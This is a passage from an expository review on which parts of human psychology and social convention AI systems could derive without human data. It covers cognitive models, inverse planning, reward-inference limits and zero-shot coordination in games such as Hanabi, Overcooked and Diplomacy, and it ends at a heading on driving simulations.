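If d is 0.5, the odds halve between day 1 and day 4, and don't halve again until day 16. Forgetting in the laboratory follows a similar curve, steep at first and then much flatter, as the theory predicts.

But all three records are social data. A learner without them could count how often storms return or animals revisit a waterhole. If those events followed the same kind of curve, the derivation would work without data about people, but the learner would still lack the value of d for human memory. Researchers who use ACT-R, Anderson's computer model of the mind, usually set d to 0.5 because that value fits experiments with people.

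Roger Shepard, an American psychologist, proposed a universal law of generalisation in 1987. A bird that falls ill after eating an orange berry has to decide whether to risk a slightly redder one. According to Shepard's law, the tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd).

In one dimension the derivation is short. Suppose that the bad berries fill an unbroken stretch of the colour scale with length s, and the bird knows only that the berry it ate lay somewhere inside. A second berry at distance d then lies inside with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The bird doesn't know s, so it averages over its prior p(s):

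g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) · p(s) ds, over all s greater than d.

If p(s) = k²·s·e^(−ks), which favours medium lengths over very short or very long ones, the answer is exactly e^(−kd). Many other priors give a similar curve. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Chris Sims derived the law differently, from the consequences of perceptual errors in any system that can transmit only a limited amount of information, and argued that it should hold for both artificial and biological systems.

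Neither derivation refers to people, and Shepard's evidence included pigeons. But d measures distance in the observer's mind. Red and violet light, for example, lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as fairly similar. Shepard inferred these distances from how often his subjects confused one stimulus with another. Someone who had never tested a human could predict the shape of the curve but wouldn't know which colours people see as similar.

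Some of that missing map may follow from the statistics of light. The theory of efficient coding, which the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961, holds that the senses should represent their usual input without wasting effort on what is predictable. Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a version of this in 1996. They trained a network to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a set of learned elements, while using as few elements as possible for each patch. Training minimised

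(reconstruction error) + λ × (total activity).

The elements that emerged were small, tilted, edge-like patterns, much like those that excite certain cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Networks trained to label photographs develop similar filters in their first layer.

The same approach explains some of what people see. They judge the tilt of a line more accurately when it is nearly vertical or horizontal, and in 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli showed that people behave as if they expect such lines to be common. That expectation closely matched the distribution of edges in photographs. People took the photographs and usually held the camera level, but a robot with a camera would probably record a similar distribution because of horizons and tree trunks.

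The human eye also has properties that the scenery doesn't determine. Most people have three types of colour receptor, many birds have four, and bees can see ultraviolet. A theorist needs to know the sensitivities and spacing of the human receptors and the amount of noise in the nerves. These are facts about bodies rather than behaviour, but somebody still has to measure them in people or look them up in an anatomy book.

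### When thinking has a price

Some of the best-known facts about human judgement are mistakes, which look like poor material for a theory of optimal behaviour. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths argued in 2020 that many of them are what an optimal thinker would do if thinking were expensive. Their resource-rational analysis picks the mental strategy h that maximises

(expected benefit of h) − (expected cost of using h).

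An invented example shows how a bias can follow. Someone estimates a quantity by starting from a number 80 units too high and adjusting it. Each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes effort worth 6 pence, while each unit of error in the final answer costs a penny. The first three adjustments save 40, 20 and 10 pence. A fourth would save only 5, so the person stops with an estimate 10 units off, biased toward the starting number. If the effort cost 3 pence, a fourth adjustment would be worthwhile and the error would fall to 5.

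Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number anchoring. The analysis predicts its direction, and that it should grow when the penalty for taking time is higher and shrink when the penalty for errors is higher. Experiments by Lieder and colleagues in 2018 found both effects. A system could derive these predictions without observing people. But the size of the bias depends on the 6 pence and on each adjustment removing half of the error, and the system couldn't derive either of those.

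Real anchoring is also less tidy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and why it is exactly as strong as it is. They accept that resource-rationality could in theory recast many biases as the best use of limited computation, but think doing so in practice would be extremely difficult. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for, to which contraception is an obvious counterexample.

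### Working backwards from actions to goals

People also expect each other to behave fairly sensibly, and use this expectation to guess what others want. Planning runs from a goal to actions, so guessing a goal from actions is planning in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into a calculation. Their model assumes that an agent usually picks good actions but sometimes errs:

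P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value).

The value of an action is higher if it leaves the agent with a shorter journey to the goal. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with A at one end and B at the other, and either could be its goal. If a step towards the goal is worth one unit more than a step away from it, each step towards A multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β. Three steps multiply them by e^(3β), which is about 20 when β = 1, enough for most purposes. If β is 0.1, the factor is only 1.35, so the observer learns almost nothing.

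A system with no human data could arrive at the exponential choice rule. It is the most random of all the rules that achieve a given average value, so it is a natural default for an agent whose mistakes have no known pattern. But β depends on how error-prone people are, so it has to be estimated from human data.

Baker and colleagues estimated β from observers' judgements. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers watched dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes with up to three marked goals. The animation paused at certain points so that the volunteers could rate how likely each goal was. If the wall in the maze had a gap and an alien went round the wall anyway, the volunteers thought the goal beyond the gap less likely, because an alien heading there would have taken the short cut. The best model allowed the alien to change goals, and its predictions correlated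 with the volunteers' ratings at 0.97.

That figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, because a crude rule based only on the alien's latest step reached 0.96. Most of the paths were easy to interpret with either method. In a second experiment, volunteers saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted earlier. The gap widened slightly, with the theory at 0.95 and the crude rule at 0.91. A model in which the goal never changed scored only 0.57.

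The best-fitting β was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. In the corridor, three steps would give odds of about 400 to 1 at the higher value and 4.5 to 1 at the lower. The estimated chance that the alien would change its goal after a step also rose, from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task was harder, and that their instructions may have mattered, because they had told volunteers that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". So one can't measure β once and then use it everywhere. These values also describe how noisy people assume an alien to be, not how noisy people are themselves.

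Inverse planning extends to simple social situations. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses it to model how an observer can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. In the model, a helper values the other agent reaching its goal. The observer has to estimate more quantities, such as how much the helper cares, but the model suggests that the concept of helping needs no human examples.

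### A network that knew only artificial agents

Inverse planning still requires researchers to specify how agents plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain tried to avoid this by training a network, ToMnet, to predict agents' behavior only from watching them. The agents were computer programs moving around small grids, so the training data contained no people.

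ToMnet has three parts. One summarises an agent's character from its past journeys, another summarises its state of mind from its current journey, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on 120 agents, some blind, some with sight but no memory, and some with both. It then predicted the behaviour of 120 new agents. Its input didn't include each agent's type, but its predictions varied to suit the type. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

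The most striking result was that ToMnet predicted how an agent with a false belief would act. Developmental psychologists test children with a story in which Sally leaves an object somewhere and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. In the grid version, an agent saw the object it wanted but had to visit another square first, and sometimes the objects swapped places out of its sight. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, yet it predicted that the agent would head back to the old location, even when its training data contained no swaps.

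It was less precise about the limits of the agents' sight, and somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect them. Still, the result supports the idea that some psychology is very general. Any agent, human or not, that sees only part of the world and remembers what it saw will sometimes act on outdated information. A system could learn this much from artificial agents.

It is less clear whether ToMnet could predict people. Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements to future work. In one of their experiments, a ToMnet trained on one population of agents predicted new members of that population better than members of others, which suggests that it might have difficulty with people. When the researchers trained it on a mixture of very predictable and very erratic agents, it learned to handle both. Training on a wide enough range of artificial agents might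 therefore work for people too, if some of those agents resemble them. Researchers would have to freeze such a network and test it on real human behaviour, because high scores on more artificial agents wouldn't show that it can predict people.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) identifies ToMnet's need for large amounts of training data as a limitation. This matters less for artificial agents, which produce data easily, than it would for people. The review also reports that a successor, ToMnet+, predicted agents' intended destinations with over 80% accuracy. Language models, which learn from human writing, have since drawn much of the interest because of their success, according to the survey of earlier work in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024).

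### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a system that could watch people indefinitely could not infer both what they want and how they go wrong from their behaviour alone. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix the problem.

They grant the observer perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. They call this behaviour π and suppose that it has two sources. A reward function R scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases included:

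p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and has to recover the planner p and the reward function R. But for any R, there is a planner that produces π. For example, three explanations predict exactly the same driving from someone who always waits at the stop line: she wants to avoid a crash and plans well, she wants a crash and reliably picks the worst way to cause one, or she wants nothing and waits by reflex.

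More observation can't rule out the possibility that a person wants to crash but is bad at it. If a planner p and a reward function R explain everything a person does, so do −p and −R, where −p reverses every want before acting on it. This problem is worse than the older one Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, that many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), because later researchers showed that combining evidence from several environments can reduce the older ambiguity.

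A prior that favors simple hypotheses does little to rule out the crash-seeker, however ridiculous that hypothesis seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, much as Solomonoff did. The sensible account gains little from this, because a program that picks the worst action is about as short as one that picks the best, and a list of what someone avoids needn't be longer than a list of what they seek. The reflex account is also simple by this measure. Any program that contains p and R can compute π, so a program for π alone, with the wants set to zero, need be only slightly longer. It may be much shorter, because it can leave out every fact about which actions are mistakes.

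This last step is the least secure, and the paper offers it as a conjecture. The evidence is that judgements about rationality seem to contain information that behaviour doesn't. In a 1984 study, for instance, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices in certain gambles are rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them.

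One reply is that the same argument would also undermine physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and one could put everything into the starting conditions and have no laws. Physicists don't take this seriously, so perhaps nobody should worry about the crash-seeker either. The comparison only partly holds, because without laws the starting conditions would have to list every later event separately, which would take an enormous program, whereas flipping the signs of a planner and a reward function makes the program barely longer.

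A better reply is to look inside the program. If the shortest program that predicts a person works by representing outcomes, scoring them and choosing the one with the highest score, then it contains a sensible account of what she wants, whatever labels anyone attaches to it. Armstrong and Mindermann explore a similar idea with a poker player called Alice. She holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet, perhaps because she wants his money. But Bob has been betting very confidently, so she may instead believe he has the one hand that beats hers and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same either way, but examining her algorithm would settle which motive she has, because the first Alice estimates her chances from the cards and the second from Bob's manner.

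To use this method, the observer has to know which parts of the algorithm represent cards, money and Bob. That is hard in a computer program with misleading variable names, and much harder in a brain. A human brain may also have nothing that corresponds neatly to a single reward function, in which case the observer would find a disorderly mix of habits, urges and plans.

Natural selection acts on behaviour, so evolution doesn't easily settle what a creature wants. A creature that wanted to starve and always failed would leave as many descendants as one that wanted to eat and succeeded. In practice, people rule out the desire to starve because they find that description absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough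 for a machine to infer the rest from data.

Their result still allows a system to predict people, since all the rival accounts of the driver predict that she will wait. The result matters when a system has to act on someone's behalf or judge which of her choices she would want help to avoid. Knowing how she goes wrong can even help here. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards lie nearby, so this choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn what they want from the direction they take.

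### Starting from optimal behaviour

If people are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly perverse, one might assume that they are nearly rational and use data to correct the details. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examined learning people's biases along these lines. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tried a particularly simple version for predicting behaviour. A network trained to imitate people usually starts with random settings, which amounts to assuming that people act at random. Yang and colleagues instead started with a network that was already good at the task.

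The task was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. To deliver a soup, they have to put three onions in a pot, start it cooking, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a counter. The researchers first trained an agent by self-play on kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. They then trained a model of human players on 20 recorded games, starting from the agent's parameters. Cornelisse and colleagues did the reverse for driving, using a policy fitted to human data to pull a self-play agent toward human behavior.

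Without the head start, the imitator never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens. With it, the imitator scored much closer to the player it was copying. Yet the two imitators were almost equally good by the usual measure, which is the probability a model gives to the player's actual next move. Human players wait on about 55% of turns because the game runs so fast, so a model can look accurate just by predicting a lot of waiting, even if it can't make soup.

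Yang and colleagues also trained agents to cooperate with each of these models. The agents whose practice partner had the head start usually earned the most when they later played with the simulated human, though sometimes only by a small margin. An agent trained only by self-play, without a human model, did better than one that had practised with the soupless imitator.

All the "humans" in these games were computer players. The researchers fitted some of the players' parameters to real people and chose others by hand, so they could compare each model with a known right answer. They say the results still need checking with real players, and the small number of test kitchens is another reason for caution. Still, it is plausible that the network learned different things from self-play and from the recordings. Self-play taught it where onions go, without demonstrations. But the self-play agent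 never waited, so the network could learn how often people pause only from the recordings.

### Strengths and feelings

General principles often predict that people will show a tendency and in which direction, but its strength has to be measured. Examples include how fast memories fade, how much effort it takes to think a little longer, and how reliably people choose well. The strength often varies with the task, the person and the wording of the instructions, so a system may need many measurements before it can predict a new case.

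Emotions are even harder to derive from general principles. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that any creature with several goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something urgent comes up. Fear fits this description well, and an AI system could derive the need for it without data about frightened people. It might also work out that falling and large predators are worth fearing. It would have more trouble predicting that many people fear public speaking more than driving, even though driving is far more likely to kill them.

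Resource limits explain even less about grief. Mourners lose sleep and appetite and neglect their work, sometimes for years, although nothing they do can bring the dead person back. Theorists have suggested that grief is a side effect of strong attachment, or that it helps people reorganise their lives. Either could be true, but a system that had derived both explanations still could not predict from them whether a widower would return to work in a week or a year.

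## Why conventions cannot be derived, and what agents trained without people do instead

General principles explain some of human psychology because one way of remembering or planning is often better than the alternatives. They explain much less about conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, because several conventions would usually work equally well.

### What makes a regularity a convention

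The standard definition of a convention comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). A regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred if the others had followed it instead. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

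Keeping left in Britain passes this test easily. Braking before a cliff fails it, because drivers would brake whatever everyone else did.

Lewis based his definition on coordination games, in which players do well by fitting in with each other's choices. In the simplest version, two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they don't.

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
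|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another. In a third, each driver tosses a fair coin. If B keeps left with probability q, A gets q on average by keeping left and 1 − q by keeping right, so A has no reason to prefer either side when q is ½. This equilibrium is bad for everyone because half of all meetings end in a crash. It is also fragile, because as soon as slightly more drivers keep left than right, everyone does better by keeping left.

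Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves the game unchanged, so any argument from the table that drivers keep left is equally good as an argument that they keep right. A reasoner could conclude that the population has probably settled on one side, but couldn't work out which side from the game alone.

The argument applies only if the reasoner's other data are symmetrical too. A photograph of an empty car could break the symmetry, because manufacturers usually put the steering wheel on the side nearer the middle of the road. The reasoner would then learn the convention from an incidental trace of it.

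The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thought that Lewis's definition was too strict. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), she described a convention as a pattern that people reproduce from earlier examples and that spreads partly through the weight of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. People don't need expectations about each other, and most people may ignore the pattern. Few new fathers hand out cigars, for example, but doing so is still a convention on her account.

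Her account makes things harder for a learner without human data. On Lewis's account, such a learner could look for coordination games and list their equilibria. But handing out cigars doesn't solve any obvious coordination problem, so the learner would have no reason to list it. A machine that hit on the same practice by chance wouldn't be following the convention either, because it hadn't copied anyone. It could still predict what people do, but on both accounts it would face the same difficulty, because which pattern people follow depends on what people did before.

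### Many coin tosses, and a few glances

Suppose that two groups each have to settle k questions like the one about sides of the road. If the questions are independent and both answers are equally likely, the groups agree on any one question with probability ½, and on all of them with probability

2^(−k).

This chance is 1 in 1,024 for ten questions and about one in a million for twenty. A machine that settles its own conventions is like one of these groups, with human society as the other. To match human society reliably, the machine needs k bits of information from somewhere.

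Real choices may be less evenly balanced. If 90% of groups would pick the same answer to each question, two groups would agree on any given question 82% of the time, but on all ten only about 14% of the time.

A learner can get these bits much more easily by observing. As in the junction example, if 95% of drivers follow the rule, each sighting of a driver keeping left multiplies the odds that the rule is "keep left" by 19. A learner who starts with even odds and sees three drivers keep left therefore reaches 6,859 to 1. This assumes that the drivers chose independently, since three cars that swerved left around the same fallen tree would be much weaker evidence.

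In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) tested how well a few observations could guide self-play. Ten simulated agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent from one kind of group did badly among agents from the other kind.

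Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave a new agent some examples of what the group it was about to join did. Training maximised

J + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where J is the agent's score in self-play and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to an action a that the group took in situation s. Twenty examples, two from each agent in the group, were enough to guide it to the right side of the road. An agent that only imitated the same twenty examples did badly. It had to learn everything from them, including how to reach a destination, whereas the self-play agent needed them only to choose between two ways of driving that it could learn by itself.

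The same method worked for a tiny language. A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. If each landmark has a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Agents from separate training runs failed to understand each other when paired. Identifying which of these codes a population uses would take about 13 bits of information, or one clear example of each of the code's three symbols being used.

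These experiments used only programs as partners. The method also assumes that the group has already settled into an equilibrium, which leaves far fewer possibilities for the examples to distinguish. An agent would have more trouble joining people who are still arguing about a rule or who follow it only when someone is watching.

Self-play can also miss a convention that is better for everyone. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with a hunting game, in which agents could gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting pays nothing unless the partner hunts too, and early in training the partner is bad at it. Ordinary self-play did not settle on hunting in any of their runs, but it often did when agents also trained on a moderate number of examples from agents that hunted.

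### Choices that stand out

People sometimes coordinate without any observations. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked 42 people to call heads or tails, hoping to match a partner, 36 chose heads. Two of the 42 picked at random would match about three times in four.

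Such choices are called focal points, and they are a serious problem for the coin-toss calculation. If one option stands out, two groups may agree far more often than they would by chance, and a clever enough reasoner might work out the convention by looking for the obvious option.

Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, and their trains to New York arrived at Grand Central. A learner with a railway map might guess the station as the meeting place. It might also pick noon as the meeting time, because the sun is highest then. But midnight is just as special astronomically, so the learner would need to know that people sleep at night to choose between them. The metal in a coin gives no reason to choose heads, but English speakers say "heads or tails" in that order.

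Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) similarly point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points typically rest on labels that mean something to the players because they share a background. But an option can also stand out because of the rules alone. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, the other nine are still interchangeable, so choosing among them earns 1/9 of a point on average. The strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can identify. A machine could work this out without knowing anything about people.

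The human body probably makes some conventions easier to guess. Most people are right-handed, so a learner who knew this might reasonably guess that people shake hands with the right. But the British and the French are about equally right-handed and drive on opposite sides of the road. Focal points like this improve the odds of guessing some conventions and leave others close to chance, and it takes some knowledge of people to tell which conventions they help with.

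### Why self-play works for chess

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without human games, but it can't settle a choice between left and right. The difference is that chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gains are the other's losses. If a player follows their half of an equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by departing from the other half, so the departure can't hurt the player. This holds even if the opponent learned from different teachers or has a strange style. If the game is balanced, the player will at least break even on average. Halves of different equilibria also combine to form an equilibrium, so an agent never has to know which one its opponent prefers.

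This guarantee does not hold in the driving game. Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, and a driver who follows the first will crash into a driver who follows the second. Lerer and Peysakhovich call such equilibria incompatible. Training for longer doesn't help, because an agent that drives only with copies of itself already gets a perfect score.

### Diplomacy without human games

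Diplomacy is a good test because it combines competition with cooperation. Seven players compete on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An army often needs support from a neighbouring army, which may belong to another player, and the support fails unless the order for it exactly matches the move. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to guess each other's plans from the moves on the board.

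In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on this game by self-play, without human data. On each turn, DORA considered a small set of promising orders for every player and computed an approximate equilibrium among them. Because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible orders, DORA also looked for better ones by making small changes to those it already had.

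DORA first played a version of Diplomacy with only two players, France and Austria, which is zero-sum. It did not need human conventions to beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck, even though the humans could practise against it first. It was not playing an equilibrium, though, because another program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.

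The full game went very differently. The researchers put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, so an even score would be one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opposing agents, had learned from records of human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
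| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A single SearchBot almost never scored against six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply the weaker player. The two DORAs differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run had found its own equilibrium, with its own habits about who supports whom and where.

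Part of the effect probably comes from pitting a lone outsider against six identical players, who can anticipate each other perfectly. But an agent that started from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, so a strong outsider can win if it has roughly the right habits.

SearchBot is only a stand-in for people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested DORA in a tournament with 62 human players, with one AI agent and six people in each game. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, which placed it 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. An even share among seven players is about 14%, so DORA was about as good as a typical entrant in a field that ran from beginners to experts. It hadn't learned human habits, but it did better among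 people than among copies of its twin.

The two agents that did best in the tournament, both versions of Diplodocus, used a human anchor, like the self-play cars of Cornelisse and colleagues. Their anchor was a model that imitates human games. Its strength varied across simulated players, so some stuck closely to human habits and others put more weight on winning. In real games, Diplodocus's own anchor was weak, so it played to win while modeling the other players as somewhat human-like.

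The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. But both versions scored about twice as high as DORA, and three experts who judged anonymised games all named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Even an agent that began by imitating people drifted away from human play when it then trained by self-play without an anchor. It scored 15% against a mixed field of AI agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

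### Agents that cope with strangers

Several research groups have since trained agents that cooperate quite well with people, even though the training used no human data. This seems to contradict the Diplomacy results, so it matters how the agents manage to cooperate.

Hu and colleagues proposed a method called other-play. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

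the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ,

where each φ swaps labels that make no difference to the game. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that pay a full point. An agent that always pulls the third lever will now usually miss its partner, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever instead.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. In tests on Hanabi, self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the score with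 new partners to 15.32. Adding a task that trained the agents to predict which of their cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same type, so agents that play well with each other may still play poorly with people. The study was small and none of the players were experts, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

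Other-play removes only the conventions that shuffling disrupts. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and this code survived because it works however the colours are shuffled. The designers also have to specify which labels are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries automatically is computationally hard. They trained a series of agents, each learning to respond to the one below it, and got competitive results without specifying the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns approximate symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

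Other-play searches for a strategy that works without a convention, but it doesn't discover which convention people use. The strategy it finds sometimes earns less than a shared convention would. Suppose that each driver in the driving game could also pull over for a guaranteed payoff of 0.6. Picking a side at random earns 0.5 on average, so an other-play driver would pull over for every oncoming car. It would be safe among strangers, but nobody could learn from its behavior which side people drive on.

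*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an agent with many partners so that it learns to adjust to them. Using the cooking game Overcooked, the researchers first trained 32 partners separately by self-play, saving each one at the start, middle and end of its training. The main agent then practised with all 96 saved versions, which included partners with different habits and some that were bad at cooking.

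In a test with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a model of human players. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. The result shows that training with a wide range of artificial partners can work better than training with a poor model of people. It doesn't show that human data are useless, because the human model was fitted to only half of 25 recorded games, spread over five kitchens.

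Without the bad cooks, the partners saved early in training, the agent's average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. Practice with them probably helped because people also pause, make mistakes and get in the way. These behaviors are mostly matters of general psychology, and an agent can prepare for them without knowing any human convention.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the setting instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In their first game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score only if they go to different green squares. An agent trained by self-play on one layout learns a fixed habit, such as always going up, and fails with a partner that has the same habit. The researchers also trained an agent by self-play while varying the positions of the squares and the agents' starting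 points. On a layout it hadn't seen, with a partner from a different training run, this agent scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an agent that responds perfectly to its partner.

Jha and colleagues then trained agents on randomly generated Overcooked kitchens and tested them with 80 people in two kitchens the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in the test kitchens. But people rated the new agents the best to work with. The new agents also bumped into people least often, which the researchers interpret as a general norm the agents had learned.

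Varying the setting may not be enough to keep agents from forming conventions, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026). In a game where both agents have to reach the same one of two goals, agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method did well on new layouts with familiar partners but much worse with new partners, which suggests that they had formed conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, some of these agents preferred to circle clockwise and others anticlockwise.

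Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They trained a population of partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them and to predict what would happen next. In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method, although the comparison did not include E3T.

### Human conventions or adaptable partners

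These agents could be good partners either because they found the conventions that people use or because they are good at adjusting to whoever they meet. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

Cooks would want to avoid bumping into each other whatever everyone else did, so avoiding collisions isn't a convention by Lewis's definition. Which way to walk round the kitchen could be a convention, and the separately trained agents disagreed about it. Strouse and colleagues say they want agents that adapt. Two players who meet face to face can pass on either side, and a good partner should switch if the human clearly prefers one.

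Zhang and colleagues could tell from their agent's internal state, better than chance, whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. In games with people, estimates from the same test loosely tracked how much experience the players said they had. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a novice it tended to choose another pot so that at least one soup would get started. The researchers found that its internal state captured broad skill rather than detailed intentions. Skill matters in any kitchen, so an agent could learn to judge it from artificial partners.

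A more direct test would use two groups of people who differ only in their habits, such as one that always circles the kitchen clockwise and one that always goes anticlockwise. An agent that had derived a human convention would favour one direction from its first step. An adaptable agent would start the same way with both groups and change after watching them, so it would get its human data during the game and need none in training.

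How well this works depends on the task. Strouse and colleagues warn that their agents need a fixed reward that matches what people care about. Someone cooking with a child, for instance, may care less about the number of soups than about letting the child stir. The agent also needs time to watch its partner and room to make mistakes. In Overcooked, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, and the other player is always in view. But a driver who meets an oncoming car on a blind bend has no time to watch and adjust, so they must already be on the correct side.

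## Driving: which road rules emerge without human drivers

A driver on a blind bend needs both physics and convention, and driving experiments can measure the two separately. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of about

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes the grip of the tyres. At 50 km/h with μ = 0.7, that is about 14 metres in Estonia and New Zealand alike. An agent can learn this distance by crashing often enough in a simulator. Which of two drivers has to stop at a junction depends on the local rules, which crashes don't reveal. Researchers can therefore count collisions to test the physics and record who gives way to test the convention. Collision counts alone would be misleading, because cars that all follow the wrong rule can avoid each other perfectly well.

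### Gigaflow

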